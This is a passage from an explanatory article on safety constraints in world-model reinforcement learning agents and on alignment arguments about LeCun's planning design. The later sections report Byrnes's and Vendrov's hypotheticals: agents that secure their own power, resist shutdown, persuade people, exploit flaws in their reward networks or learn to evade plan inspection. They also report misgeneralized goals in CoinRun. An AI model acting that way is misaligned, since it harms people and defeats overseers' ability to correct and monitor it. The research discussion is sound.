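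The usual way to enforce the budget is a *Lagrange multiplier* μ, which acts as a price per unit of safety cost. (Most papers write it as λ, which here is the weight in the λ-return.) The actor trains to minimise

$$\hat J_{\text{task}} + \mu\,\big(\hat J_{\text{safe}} - b\big)$$

where the two $\hat J$ terms are the predicted cumulative costs. With a constant μ, this would be the old formula with a fixed penalty. Instead, the agent adjusts the price as it trains:

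$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \alpha\,(\hat J_{\text{safe}} - b)\big)$$

The price rises while the predicted safety cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the safety budget is 25 and the Lagrange multiplier, which weights safety cost against task cost, is 0.45. Driving fast has a task cost of 100 and a safety cost of 30, while driving carefully has a task cost of 103 and a safety cost of 24. Leaving out the budget term, which is the same for both, the weighted totals are 113.5 for fast driving and 113.8 for careful driving, so training favours fast driving. Its predicted safety cost is 5 over budget, so with a step size α of 0.02 the multiplier rises to 0.55. The totals become 116.5 for fast driving and 116.2 for careful driving, so training now favours careful driving.

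### One update in LAMBDA

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, applied this scheme to the first Dreamer. Their agent, LAMBDA, maintains an approximate probability distribution over the weights of its world model, so it can draw several plausible versions of the model. One update has six steps:

1. LAMBDA draws 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps and trains the world model on them, including the predictor of safety costs.
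2. It draws five versions of the world model. From each of the 1,600 recorded states, every version generates a 15-step rollout with the current actor.
3. It computes the λ-returns of the task reward and the safety cost in each version, and keeps the highest of the five for both.
4. The two critics train towards these values.
5. The actor trains to raise the task reward minus the priced safety cost.
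6. The multiplier moves up or down, depending on whether the average safety λ-return is above the budget.

LAMBDA makes 100 such updates per real episode, which adds up to 12 million imagined steps.

Keeping the highest predicted task reward makes the agent optimistic, so it tries behaviour that might earn more reward, and real experience then corrects the estimate. The agent also keeps the highest predicted safety cost, which makes it pessimistic about safety. If the five versions have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest prediction is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average. But if none of the versions has learned about a danger, the highest prediction will miss it too.

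The number LAMBDA compares with the budget must also be on the same scale. The budget of 25 counts undiscounted safety costs over an episode of 1,000 steps, while the safety critic uses a discount factor of 0.995. LAMBDA repeats each action for two steps, so a robot that incurs exactly 25, spread evenly, incurs 0.05 per decision. A perfect critic would predict at most 0.05/0.005 = 10. Unless the program converts one scale to the other, this robot appears to be well under budget. As and colleagues advise users to tune the safety discount factor to improve constraint satisfaction, which suggests that the scale matters in practice.

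### Why the direction of the error matters

Suppose the safety critic always predicts 80% of the true safety cost, and the budget is 25. The multiplier stops rising when the predicted cost reaches 25. The constraint then appears satisfied, but the true cost is 25/0.8 = 31.25, a quarter over budget.

A task critic with the same error would do little harm, because multiplying every prediction by 0.8 leaves their order unchanged. If the safety critic's predictions are instead 5 too low at every state, the error cancels in the actor's gradient, as it would for a task critic, but the multiplier settles at a true safety cost of 30. The safety critic's predictions have to be right in absolute terms because the agent compares them with a fixed limit.

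Overestimation makes the agent too cautious. If the critic predicts 120% of the true safety cost, the multiplier keeps rising until the true cost falls to 20.8, and the robot waits at crossings it could have used within its budget. The problem is worst when the budget is zero. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that their models could predict a very small positive safety cost even in a completely safe state. With a budget of zero, a planner may then reject every plan, so they set the budget to 2 for tasks with camera images.

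One remedy, used in a planning version of SafeDreamer, is to update the multiplier with the safety cost measured in each real episode instead of the cost the critic predicts. If the critic predicts 80% of the true cost everywhere, the multiplier rises to 1.25 times what it would be with an accurate critic, and the true cost still falls to the limit.

Raising the weight on predicted safety costs doesn't help with a danger that the critic misses entirely. If the critic predicts zero safety cost for crossing the plaza, the penalty is zero at any weight. Collisions there keep raising the weight, so the robot becomes more and more cautious about the dangers the critic does predict while continuing to cross the plaza.

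### Measured underestimation

Safety critics tend to underestimate safety costs, at least in agents without a world model. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied SAC-Lag, which adds a safety critic and a multiplier to SAC. SAC-Lag has no world model, and its critics learn from recorded real transitions. During training, Wu and colleagues ran the current actor for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted safety cost with the critic's prediction. On the two tasks they present, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at keeping to its safety budget.

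Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for CPO and PID Lagrangian, two other methods without a world model. Both consistently underestimated the safety cost during training.

Both teams blame the selection effect described earlier, which applies to safety costs whenever the actor is penalized for them. The same effect occurs in a Dreamer agent, where the actor can also exploit errors in the predicted dynamics and safety costs. These experiments don't show how large the resulting bias would be in such an agent.

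Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several safety critics from different random weights and use their mean prediction plus k times their standard deviation. With k = 0, the agent exceeded its safety budget much more often, and on two of the tasks it never learned to stay within it. A larger k generally lowered the safety cost, but too large a k also limited the task reward. The estimate is less reliable when safety costs are rare. On a button-pressing task with sparse safety costs, the prediction was not above the true cost early in training, even with the standard deviation term added.

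They also tested their method on an advertising platform, where each of 47,244 advertisers had a target return on investment. With its deliberately pessimistic critic, the method still missed 17.3% of targets in the fourth week, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Advertisers' payments were more than twice as high as under the best of those.

### Results for LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

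As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks, in which simulated robots navigate, push a box or press buttons among obstacles. The robot sees only images from its own camera. The table gives LAMBDA's results with a safety cost budget of 25 per episode. Higher returns are better, and the last column is the average safety cost over all of training.

| Task | Task return | Safety cost per episode after training | Safety cost per 1,000 steps during training |
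|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only one of four algorithms to end within budget on all six tasks; the other three had no world model. On PointPush1, LAMBDA stayed within budget but did not learn the task, because the box hid the goal from the camera. It succeeded when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. A version that averaged the five models' predictions instead of taking the highest learned less safe and less successful behaviour, which supports mixing optimism and pessimism.

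SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3 with a second two-hot critic that predicts safety costs. Two of its versions plan at every decision, and a third trains an actor in 15-step imagined rollouts. On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, the trained actor earned rewards similar to LAMBDA's at a 94.3% lower safety cost. Huang and colleagues had lowered LAMBDA's cost budget from 25 to 2 to match SafeDreamer's, so LAMBDA had a stricter budget than in its original tests.

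They also compared the trained actor with agents that have no safety constraint:

| Task | SafeDreamer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | return 763, safety cost 0.04 | DreamerV3: return 775, safety cost 580 |
| FormulaOne | return 25.3, safety cost 0.43 | DreamerV3: return 32.2, safety cost 56.4 |
| MetaDrive | arrived in 100% of tests, safety cost 2.2 | PPO with a shaped reward: arrived in 72%, safety cost 14.1 |

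Avoiding wheel skids in Car-Racing reduced the return by less than 2%, while avoiding barriers in FormulaOne reduced it by about a fifth. The MetaDrive result comes from only ten test drives. Its safety cost of 2.2 means the car still spent about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road.

Huang and colleagues summed the predictions over the rollout instead of averaging them, to bring the trained actor's safety cost closer to zero. With 15 steps, the sum they compare with the budget is 15 times the average. This is a strong form of pessimism that doesn't depend on the critic being uncertain.

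### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe SafeDreamer as the state of the art on image-based Safety-Gym tasks, but say that Dreamer-based methods struggle with large continuous spaces. Their agent, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2 and combines a planner with a safe actor. The actor proposes plans, and the planner looks for plans whose predicted reward is no lower than the proposals' average and whose predicted safety cost is no higher than their average. If it finds none, it falls back on the actor's proposals.

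Comparing plans with each other this way cancels errors they all share. If every predicted safety cost is 5 too low, the same plans pass. But the actor still trains against a fixed budget of 0.1, so a shared error can make it unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations and better results than earlier methods on a range of control tasks.

*PIGDreamer* (2025) gives its critics information that the robot won't have after deployment. Two world models imagine each rollout in parallel, one from the robot's ordinary observations and one with extra data from the simulator. The actor receives only the first model's state, while the two critics receive the states of both models. The critics can use the extra data because the actor doesn't need them after training.

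*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the constraint to vision-language-action models trained inside a world model that generates video. It keeps the task reward and the safety cost separate and trains with GRPO, which has no critic. This avoids errors from fitting a critic, but the safety costs still come from imagined video, where errors build up over long rollouts.

### Rare disasters within the budget

Even with a perfect safety critic, a limit on the average safety cost per episode permits rare disasters. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step has a safety cost of at most 1, an average limit of 25 allows the robot to spend one episode in 40 entirely in contact with obstacles, provided the other 39 have no safety cost.

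A common response is to constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 10%, the worst four of those 40 episodes have an average safety cost of 250, ten times the budget. To bring that average down to 25, the robot could have only one such episode in 400.

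The safety critic then has to predict the distribution of the cumulative safety cost, not just its mean. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) approximates this distribution as normal, so the critic needs to predict only a mean and a variance. In the example, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives a slightly pessimistic CVaR of 299 for the worst 10%, but for the worst 2.5% it gives 390 when the correct value is 1,000.

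*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) learns the quantiles of the cost distribution, so it doesn't have to assume the distribution's shape. The targets for one state's quantiles use the next state's quantiles instead of their mean, so a rare cost far in the future isn't averaged away as it propagates back to earlier states. Such critics can be fragile, however. When the experimenters gave the safety critic the random weight perturbations they use for their reward critics, its CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent broke its constraints.

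Learning the whole distribution doesn't help if the training data contains no disasters, because the critic then has no examples of the tail to learn from. The plaza recordings, for example, may happen to contain no collisions.

### Scarce examples and violations during training

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that when all transitions share one replay buffer, safe ones gradually replace unsafe ones as the agent becomes safer. The predicted safety costs of dangers that the agent has learned to avoid can then drift towards zero, and the agent may return to those dangers.

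LAMBDA counters this by giving unsafe steps more weight when it trains its predictor of safety costs. SafeDreamer's cost also tended to fall further with a higher weight. Reweighting raises the predicted risk wherever the model state doesn't determine whether a step is unsafe. If 1% of such steps are unsafe and each counts ten times, the predictor learns a probability of 9.2%. This pessimistic error may be what the designers want, but it uses up the budget faster.

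MICE, proposed by Gao and colleagues, stores recent unsafe states in a separate memory and adds an extra safety cost to states that resemble them. It reduces this extra cost when the critic's predictions exceed the safety costs of real trajectories, so that the agent doesn't become overly cautious. MICE had significantly fewer safety violations than the methods it was compared with, and similar task performance.

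More training examples don't help the critic if the model state leaves out what makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that controllers can be unsafe when this information is missing. SafeDreamer's experiments are consistent with this, since the safety cost did not fall when Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct its observations.

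The agent also needs examples of danger to learn from. LAMBDA's multiplier starts at one millionth, so safety costs have almost no effect on the actor at first. Its safety cost averaged about 36 per 1,000 steps over all of training, well above the budget of 25 that it met at the end. As and colleagues left open how to stay within the budget during training as well.

Training on existing recordings avoids new safety violations. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving agent this way in DreamerV3 rollouts, and *FOSP* (2024) starts from recordings and then fine-tunes the agent online, including on real-world tasks. But *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that fixed data can make a safety critic underestimate costs. It therefore judges safety by the upper end of an ensemble's cost predictions, which rules out some safe policies.

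*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses safety violations during online learning. Its agent starts with policies known to be safe and keeps a set of world models that are consistent with its data. A policy passes the safety test if its highest expected safety cost in any of these models is within the allowed limit. The agent explores where the models are most uncertain, using only policies that pass or are close enough to one that does. As the data rule out more models, more policies pass.

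They prove that this keeps the agent within budget throughout learning with high probability, if the dynamics are smooth enough and the initial policies are safe. The proof covers an idealised version that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method with well-understood error bounds. The practical version, which can use a Dreamer-type world model, had significantly fewer violations in tests with camera images, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. The guarantee limits only the expected safety cost per episode, so the robot that spends one episode in 40 against an obstacle would still satisfy it.

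## Arguments that critic error produces unintended goals

Some AI safety researchers worry about critic errors in agents far more capable than a delivery robot. If the critic misjudges futures, an agent that searches for the ones the critic rates best may competently pursue something its designers never wanted. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made this argument in 2023 about a design by Yann LeCun.

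### LeCun's design

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) sketches an agent that plans with a learned world model, but he leaves many details open.

The agent's cost has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is a hard-wired function that rates the discomfort of a state, such as a low battery or a dangerous force on a robot's arm. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Each part has several terms, and the total is

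$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

where IC stands for intrinsic cost and TC for "trainable cost", the critic. A module called the *configurator* sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task.

To choose an action, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The agent adds up C(s) over those states, and the actor changes the sequence to lower the total. The agent then carries out the first action or first few, and plans again. Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a policy network to imitate its best plans, and later use that network to act without planning.

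In LeCun's design, a plan's total includes the critic's prediction at every imagined state, while TD-MPC2 uses its critic only after the last one. If LeCun's critic predicts 5 too low at each of ten states, the total is 50 too low.

The critic learns from a memory. While the agent plans and acts, it stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. In the simplest version of training, the agent retrieves a state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

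$$\big(\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\big)^2$$

This critic predicts the cost at one later moment, not a cumulative cost. If δ is 20 seconds, the target does not include the cost of a collision after 5 seconds. LeCun mentions discounted sums of future costs, and distributions of them, as more complex alternatives.

The simple target doesn't contain the critic's own prediction, so it can't pass on errors through bootstrapping. But the stored costs reflect the agent's earlier behaviour, as does the data in DreamerV3's replay buffer. The memory can also hold imagined states, and the critic learns the world model's mistakes from them.

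LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, in order to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain how the drift would happen, but if training could change the function that computes the cost, the quickest way to a low cost might be to make that function output low numbers everywhere.

The weights $u_i$ can still change. A safety term with a weight near zero has almost no effect, even if the term itself is unchanged. LeCun sees this danger and suggests giving the configurator only simple control over the intrinsic cost, because complex control could make the basic drives hard to manage. He leaves open how the configurator learns to do its job.

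LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, titled *World Models* like Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, still present his 2022 design as his long-term vision. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use it only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes reinforcement learning as the process that gives a value function feedback on whether its estimate was too high or too low. So he expects the critic to make errors and real outcomes to correct them.

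### Byrnes's argument

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that an agent of this kind could be safe, but claims that nobody knows what to write into the intrinsic cost to make it safe.

Byrnes begins with the drives that LeCun suggests, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid an empty battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. It might persuade people to recharge it, or recharge itself without their permission. Safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from the same means, such as resources, control and continued operation. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives wouldn't help much, because useful goals such as designing a better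 solar cell have the same side effect.

The strength of this effect depends on the cost function. If every step has a positive cost and costs stop when the agent is off, then being switched off gives the lowest total cost, just as a falsely predicted ending lowered the robot's estimate of its future cost. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects negative costs, which LeCun compares to pleasure, or if an undelivered parcel would keep adding to its cost after shutdown.

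LeCun also proposes social drives, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes tries to work out how to build one. People could watch videos from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" and "Is a human in pain right now?". The designers would train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

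This network could give an excellent score to a horrifying scene because the scene contains company, joy and praise, and no pain. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they praise it in their delirium. He adds that an AI with such a cost function wouldn't necessarily want this, just as he isn't trying to get heroin, but he guesses that a failure of this general sort is likely.

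Behind the example are two problems of *out-of-distribution generalisation*, which means making predictions for inputs unlike the training data:

- The frozen network learned from labelled videos, and it has to rate whatever the agent later perceives or brings about.
- The critic learned from past intrinsic costs, and it has to predict the intrinsic cost of plans that nobody has tried.

Byrnes calls both problems *adversarial*, because the agent's own search looks for inputs on which these networks give wrong outputs. An agent that enjoys films of happy people might start editing them and discover that certain textures get an absurdly good score from the frozen network. The critic's errors can be exploited in the same way whenever the agent considers a wide range of plans. If the critic rates one strange plan far too favorably, the search will tend to pick that plan, and the agent will see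 it as a brilliant idea rather than as exploiting a flaw in the critic.

### The two problems as errors in cost

In a footnote, Byrnes links the two problems to a common distinction in AI safety. *Outer alignment* means that the intrinsic cost tracks what the designers intended. *Inner alignment*, as he uses the term here, means that a plan's appeal to the agent tracks the intrinsic cost that would result from carrying it out.

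A failure of outer alignment is a specification error. This includes mistakes in the frozen network, even though the network is learned, because its output is the cost function in LeCun's design. They are not cost-prediction errors, since there is no separate written formula for the network to match. Inner alignment failures cover the other errors, including fit error in the critic and dynamics error in the world model.

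Suppose the delivery robot has a frozen network that lowers the cost when people nearby look happy. The robot can choose between its usual road, a street with a large poster of smiling faces, and a tunnel it has never used. The world model is accurate, and each cost is the total for a trip.

| Route | Intended cost | Cost from the fixed function | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road | 45 | 45 | 45 |
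| Street with the poster | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Tunnel | 70 | 70 | 25 |

The robot first picks the tunnel because the critic's prediction of its cost is 45 too low. The trip's recorded cost is 70, so the critic can learn from the error. The robot then picks the street with the poster. The recorded cost there is 35, which matches the prediction, so the critic has no error to learn from, and the robot will keep taking that street even though its intended cost is 60.

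So real experience can correct the critic, as LeCun expects, but only after the agent has carried out the bad plan. That may be acceptable for a tunnel, but Byrnes has in mind agents that can invent new technology, and one of their plans could change the world more than anything in the critic's training data.

A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's internal codes, not camera images. Byrnes replied that this might make the frozen network harder to fool, but also harder to train, because people would have to label codes they can't read. He also asked how a fixed function could keep working while the world model changes its codes. The Memory Maze experiments by Burchi and colleagues lend some support to this concern, since a frozen actor and critic could not keep up with a changing world model. A hard-wired cost function would have the same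 problem, and its output for the same street corner could change without anyone editing the function.

One commenter responded that the world model could learn very slowly, perhaps with little change to its high-level concepts over five years, so that people and safety mechanisms could keep up. This would give up much of the quick adaptation that LeCun wants from a world model.

Byrnes has since applied the argument to another design. In April 2025 he published *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect future AI to learn mostly from its own experience, with rewards based on user feedback and measured signals. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may work this way but argues that nobody knows how to choose the rewards. In December 2025 he called for a research field on designing reward functions. By then he emphasized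 the cost function more than the critic.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Byrnes's second problem implies that a critic can fit its training data and still be badly wrong elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO, an actor-critic method without a world model, and then changed the games.

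In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward (10) and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal. The CoinRun agents did this even though their reward function was correct. They were not exploiting a specification error, since they scored badly on the reward function as written and an agent exploiting such an error would score well.

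Without a definition of "using skills for a goal", any odd behaviour might count. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. Its probability is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ if it came from an arbitrary policy. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

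The definition was tested in a grid world small enough to calculate both numbers. A policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with only 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation takes too much computation in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behavior.

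Other games produced other wrong goals:

- Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89% of the time.
- Agents rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went out of their way to collect every key in mazes where keys were plentiful.

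The keys are the most worrying case for Byrnes's argument, because a key is only a means to open a chest, yet the agents had learned to keep collecting keys even when extra keys were no longer useful.

Designers can sometimes reduce the problem easily if they know what to vary. CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

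A more systematic approach uses *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves in an environment and the best result possible there. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores it has a regret of 10 in those levels but only 0.1 on average, so training on the average may leave the fault in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately optimises the average, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation, although they didn't always find the policies the theory describes. The designers still have to include levels where the coin is away from the wall.

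### When the actor and the critic disagree

In the failures described so far, the actor follows a critic that is wrong. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed another possible failure, in which the actor learns something other than lowering the critic's predicted cost, a problem that better critics would not solve.

Langosco and colleagues looked for both failures in CoinRun. They first examined the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic predicted much higher value at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they calculated which parts of an image most influenced the prediction, the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, so the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

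In a further test, the end wall was permeable. An agent that followed its critic would stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the place by the wall most.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. The agent never got past the wall during training, so no update distinguished between them. PPO, like DreamerV3, uses its critic only during training, so the mismatch between actor and critic at test time has no effect on what the actor does.

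This is good evidence that one can't infer an agent's goal from its critic, but weaker evidence that the critic has a goal of its own. A critic predicts how much reward the current actor will receive, and its high rating for the wall could simply be a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar level. Langosco and colleagues also argue that, whether or not the critic has a goal, an actor could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true values.

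An agent that planned with this critic would instead stop at the wall and miss the coin, because it would consult the critic at every decision. In LeCun's design, then, the critic's error would control behaviour directly while the agent plans. Once the agent trains a policy to imitate its plans, that policy could learn yet another rule, such as "go right until something blocks the way".

### Adding a world model

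The CoinRun experiment didn't test agents that learn in imagination, but a world model wouldn't necessarily help. A Dreamer agent trained on the same levels would have seen coins only beside the end wall. It would probably imagine them only there, so generating more rollouts wouldn't help it distinguish the coin from the wall.

A Dreamer agent also has a reward predictor, which could learn the wrong thing too. It might respond to the coin, to the wall, or to both together. Repeating the moved-coin and permeable-wall tests on DreamerV3 would show what each of the three networks had learned. If the critic had learned to value the wall, further imagined rollouts with moved coins could correct it as long as the reward predictor responded to the coin, but would reinforce the critic's error if the reward predictor also responded to the wall.

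A better world model can even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with learned models of transitions and reward. Improving the transition model would usually make the policy more competent in new situations, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, the policy would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Where the argument goes beyond experiments

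Experiments support the early steps of Byrnes's argument well. Searching for a low predicted cost does find errors, as the vanishing fireballs in Doom showed, and the theorems on exploitable models suggest that such errors nearly always exist. Some inputs also fool learned classifiers, as researchers have shown many times for image networks. CoinRun shows that a critic can learn the wrong feature when that feature fits the training data perfectly.

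The later steps require an agent to deceive people or keep them from interfering, which none of these agents could do. An agent would need a world model that predicts how people will react, and plans long enough for control over them to become useful. A CoinRun agent has neither. The agent that collected extra keys overvalued a means to an end, but it did so because keys had been useful in training, not because it had worked out that they would give it more options.

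Byrnes's conclusion also requires an error that remains after ordinary testing and does lasting harm the first time the system is put to serious use. In the experiments, people saw the failure, changed the training levels and tried again. Such an error may be more likely in a system that makes plans unlike anything in its tests, but experiments with game agents can't establish how likely it is.

LeCun rejects the conclusion outright. An interview by Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun attributes recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep such agents away from outside systems. Those incidents are poor evidence for or against his own design because they involved language-model agents, which don't choose their actions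 by searching for plans with a separate world model and critic.

### Guardrail costs

LeCun would address safety concerns by building limits into the agent's objective. In slides from a talk, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants AI systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within strict guardrails. His examples include broad guardrails, such as subservience to humans and empathy, and specific rules, such as not running people over or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

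The strongest argument for guardrails is that they bypass the critic. In LeCun's 2026 slides, the agent applies them directly to every predicted state in a plan. Suppose a guardrail adds 1,000 to a plan's cost whenever the delivery robot comes within a metre of a person, and the critic underestimates the cost of the plaza by 20. If the plan includes a near miss, the critic's error is too small to offset the guardrail. Training can't weaken the rule either, because it is fixed. An engineer can also test a simple rule about distance much more thoroughly than a network that predicts future cost.

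This protection covers only the length of the plan. Beyond that, the critic has to predict guardrail costs like any others, and it can underestimate them. The guardrail also depends on the predicted states, so it doesn't help if the world model fails to predict the cyclist. Even a rule about distance needs a way to recognise a person in the model's codes, probably another learned network.

Guardrails are weakest for the most ambitious items on LeCun's list, such as subservience and empathy. These are harder to specify than "Don't run people over", which is close to a rule an engineer could write down, and Byrnes's question about what to put into the intrinsic cost for them is still open. A stricter rule could also make the agent useless, since a robot that must never risk upsetting anyone may be unable to leave the depot.

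Part of the disagreement is about when the rules have to be right. Commenters on the essay *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* describe LeCun's approach as one in which engineers add safeguards, watch how the system behaves, and fix what goes wrong. Byrnes thinks the problem may take a long time to solve even with trial and error. He fears that researchers will learn to build such agents long before they learn to make them care about people, so he wants work on the intrinsic cost to come first.

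### Inspecting the plan

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022) also argues that LeCun's design makes an agent much easier to understand. A trained policy network outputs an action with no explanation, whereas a planner chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular state that it rates favorably, and that prediction is available to examine. If people can read the predicted states, they can check a plan for catastrophic ones before the agent carries it out.

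Such a check would catch critic errors that people can recognise. If the critic rates the tunnel at 25 because of a fluke, an inspector who sees the robot's predicted route can ask why it is going there, even without understanding the critic.

Several commenters doubted that people could read the predicted states. One called the world model "a big old pile of vectors". LeCun's version may be harder to read than Dreamer's, because he wants world models that predict abstract codes and never reconstruct an image. Someone would have to train a separate network to translate the codes, and that network could make mistakes on unusual plans, where inspection matters most.

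Vendrov himself acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn how the inspection works and avoid it. He adds that if designers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might make decisions of its own, so the visible plan would no longer explain the agent's behaviour. He concludes that safety would depend heavily on testing and on how much power people give the agent, much as it does with self-driving cars.

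Another gap is the policy network that LeCun includes to save time, which imitates the agent's plans. When the agent acts from this network, there is no plan to inspect, and the same is true of Dreamer agents, which always choose actions with a policy network.

### Staying near familiar situations

If critics fail on unfamiliar inputs, designers could penalise the agent for straying from familiar ones. The search would then cover fewer strange plans, and the critic would mostly rate situations it had trained on. Dreamer 4 similarly penalises the agent for departing from its imitation policy, and the agent still improved.

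Byrnes says in a footnote that this reply contains "a kernel of a promising research direction", but he doesn't know how to turn it into a workable plan. The obvious versions would also cripple the agent's ability to learn new things, make new connections and do research.

How much that matters depends on the job. A delivery robot can be useful on roads it knows, and its owners may gladly give up a clever shortcut. A system meant to invent a better solar cell has to consider designs that nobody has tried. Its good plans will be unfamiliar as well as its dangerous ones, so a penalty strong enough to exclude the dangerous ones could also exclude the invention.

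Staying near familiar states also doesn't correct errors in those states. The robot uses the street with the poster every day, and the street's estimated cost is wrong each time.

### Turner's objections

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questions how both LeCun and his critics think about goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations came before it, and that the trained policy does not pursue reward itself. What the policy pursues, if anything, depends on which computations were strengthened.

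A delivery robot might learn to wait at crossings because waiting was followed by lower costs than its critic had predicted. The trained actor needn't represent the cost at all, let alone want it to be low, and it wouldn't necessarily tamper with its cost function if it got the chance. CoinRun fits this view well, since the actor's rule was neither "get the reward" nor "get to where the critic's rating is best".

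By this argument, a critic error affects the actor's behaviour only if training rollouts come near it, because otherwise it never changes the actor's weights. Errors that rollouts do reach can shape behaviour even if the actor doesn't want a high score. The controllers in Doom learned the fireball trick because training strengthened the movements that produced high scores.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner also objects to designing agents whose aim is to find plans that some evaluator, or *grader*, rates highly. He argues that any realistic grader will overrate some plans, and that such an agent is looking for exactly those. Designers who improve the grader must then keep ahead of the agent's search for the grader's remaining errors. Turner prefers an agent that cares about the outcome itself. For example, a robot that cares about cyclists has no reason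 to look for a plan that merely gets a good safety rating, and would want to avoid flaws in its own ratings.

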